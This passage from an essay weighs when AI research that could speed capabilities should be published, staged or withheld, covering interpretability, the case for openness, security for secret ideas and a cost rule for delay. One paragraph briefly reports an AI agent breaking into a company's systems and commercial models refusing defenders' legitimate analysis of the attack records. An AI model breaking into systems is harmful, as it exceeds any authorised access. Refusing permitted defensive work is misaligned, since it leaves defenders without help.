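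A commenter replied that people rarely come up with ideas that improve AI much, and hardly ever by accident. In the commenter's view, researchers already have too many ideas, and knowing which ones work is the valuable part. The commenter made an exception for anyone who has found a simple trick that improves training or makes better use of GPUs, and has confirmed it in small or medium-sized experiments. That person should reconsider publishing it. This exception closely describes an idea-limited result with good evidence behind it.

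Another commenter assumed that capability researchers outnumber safety researchers by more than ten to one and are equally able. On that assumption, AI progress would speed up by less than 10 per cent even if every safety researcher switched to improving AI. If they stopped publishing and this halved the pace of safety research, safety would lose much more. The original writer answered with reinforcement learning from human feedback, which had helped OpenAI turn a text predictor into a very useful product. The commenter was sceptical of that example, but one exceptional result can matter more than hundreds of ordinary ones. The average contribution is therefore a poor guide to whether to publish, delay or withhold an exceptional result.

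The two sides disagree less than the post suggests, since its author later explained that he or she wrote it partly to make people consider the decision at all. A general rule against publishing untested ideas is hard to justify, as the alignment researcher who turned against secrecy also argued. Both sides have reason to be careful about publishing cheap improvements that have been tested.

### Interpretability

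Interpretability researchers try to work out how a trained model produces its answers. Their findings could help people detect a dangerous model or design a more capable one. Two researchers in the field looked at whether interpretability had sped up AI development. They knew of no attempt to make a model easier to understand that had also made it more capable. But they found two papers on improving AI whose authors confirmed that interpretability work at Anthropic had been a core motivation.

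This short list did not reassure them. Interpretability may have done little for capabilities only because it was not yet good enough to be useful. If so, it will become more hazardous as it becomes more valuable for safety.

One recommendation is to publish most work widely and riskier work in steps. Researchers can first share a document with a few trusted people, then post it on a specialist forum, then release a preprint, and finally submit it to a conference. Methods for detecting what a model has learned seem to carry less risk, and further examples of a known finding carry very little. Fundamental insights into how networks work are riskier because they could lead to better designs. This resembles the difference between a result that readers still have to turn into something useful and one they can apply at once.

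These steps are not very secure, because a forum post sometimes spreads on social media and reaches more people than a preprint would, and a single careless reader can give away an idea-limited result. The colleagues consulted disagreed about how much caution is healthy. One thought it was often better to avoid work that is too risky to publish. Another thought newcomers worried far too much, since a first project without a mentor is unlikely to produce a dangerous advance.

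### The case for openness

Defenders of open publication have reasons besides doubting the hazards. *Reducing malicious use of synthetic media research* (2019) identifies two: openness spreads the benefits of research across society, and it lets researchers criticise and build on one another's work. Whittlestone and Ovadya pointed out that the Montréal Declaration, a statement of principles for responsible AI, calls for AI research that everyone can access, but also for limits on publication when misuse is very likely and would endanger public health or safety.

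Openness lets others check a result but doesn't guarantee that anyone will. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (Navaie, 2026) reports a pilot study of ten alignment papers, none of which cited an independent replication, an outside audit or an external test of its central claim. Because the sample is so small, the true share of papers citing such a check could be as high as 28 per cent. Withholding code and logs would make these checks even rarer, so readers of an execution-limited paper would have to take more of it on trust.

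One argument against withholding a model is that secrecy may delay defenders more than capable attackers. A state agency may steal the model or train a copy on its outputs, while a volunteer who maintains public software has to wait. Commey describes a case from July 2026, when an AI agent broke into Hugging Face's systems. The company's staff tried to analyse the attack with commercial models, which refused because the records contained real attack code. They finished the work with GLM 5.2, an open model that they ran themselves. Commey adds that faster access for defenders doesn't by itself justify a release, since it also helps opportunistic attackers.

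Others care most about who gets to take part. Ai2's *Who gets to understand AI?* (2026) explains that the research institute releases training data and code as well as weights so that people can understand AI systems as well as use them. Konwinski (2026), in *Concentration of power in AI is a risk, not a solution*, accepts that AI could help people carry out cyberattacks or make biological weapons, but objects to a future in which a few companies decide who may work at the frontier and what they may research. Withholding execution details could bring that future closer, because it keeps the know-how with the companies that already own the compute.

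Secrecy also harms research, including safety research. Stanford HAI's *Universities must reclaim AI research for the public good* treats DeepMind's embargoes as part of companies' general retreat from openness, and calls on universities to continue the tradition of open research. *On closed-door AI safety research* accepts that hazard can be a legitimate reason to withhold a finding, but reports anecdotal evidence that AI companies have also kept some safety research unpublished to avoid bad publicity. A company could cite a rule against publishing hazardous papers to hide that motive.

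These are good reasons to make openness the default. *Strategic Implications of Openness in AI Development*, a preliminary analysis, also judged the short-term effects of more openness to be mostly beneficial. But these reasons don't settle what to do with a particular hazardous paper. For an execution-limited result, authors can keep many of the benefits of openness by publishing the idea and the measurements and letting selected outsiders check the code. This doesn't work for an idea-limited result, because anyone who checks it properly learns the method.

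### Keeping a short idea secret

A company that withholds an idea also has to stop it from leaking. Brass-Gershovich and colleagues set out five levels of security for algorithmic insights, each meant to stop a more capable thief than the one before. The first two add little to ordinary good practice, such as encrypting devices and sharing sensitive research only with the teams that need it. The third, designed to stop criminal gangs and disloyal employees, adds formal compartments and bans personal devices for AI research. At the fourth, designed to stop most operations by foreign intelligence agencies, staff follow strict travel rules and report their relationships. At the fifth, nobody works on the protected ideas remotely, nobody belongs to more than one of the top compartments, and some staff may live on site.

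A company can keep weights on a few guarded servers, but researchers have to talk about ideas to use them. The highest security levels therefore interfere with research, and some measures take years to prepare. A university group could hardly go beyond the second level, so withholding a short idea may only delay its spread until somebody leaks or rediscovers it.

### Who pays for a wrong label

Suppose a reviewer labels a result execution-limited when most readers could use it, and the authors publish the idea. The authors get credit for work that harms other people, such as the victims of a new kind of fraud, and nobody can reverse the mistake once the idea is public.

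If the reviewer makes the opposite mistake, the authors withhold something that few people could have used. They may lose credit or a job offer, other researchers may repeat the work, and defenders go without it. The authors can publish later, but that does not recover the lost time.

This difference is a reason to wait when the label is in doubt, but not to wait every time. Let $p$ be the chance that a supposedly execution-limited result is really idea-limited, $r$ the chance that further review would reveal this, $H$ the harm that withholding it would then prevent, and $D$ the cost of the wait. Waiting is worthwhile if

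$$p\,r\,H > D$$

With $p$ at 5 per cent and $r$ at 50 per cent, the harm has to be more than 40 times the loss from waiting to justify a delay. Harm that large is plausible for a method that could help thousands of criminals, but not for a slightly better way to sort training data.

When a company restricts access mainly to protect its revenue, much of the harm falls on defenders. Commey notes that companies can also release too much, for example to undercut a competitor's product, even though other people would suffer from the misuse.

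A decision to withhold a result can be reversed only if somebody reviews it. Navaie proposes four levels of disclosure and a formal procedure for judging information hazards. A research group could more simply record who decided to withhold a result, why, and when they will review the decision. Publication can't be reversed, even though a label that was right at the time can become wrong as AI agents improve.
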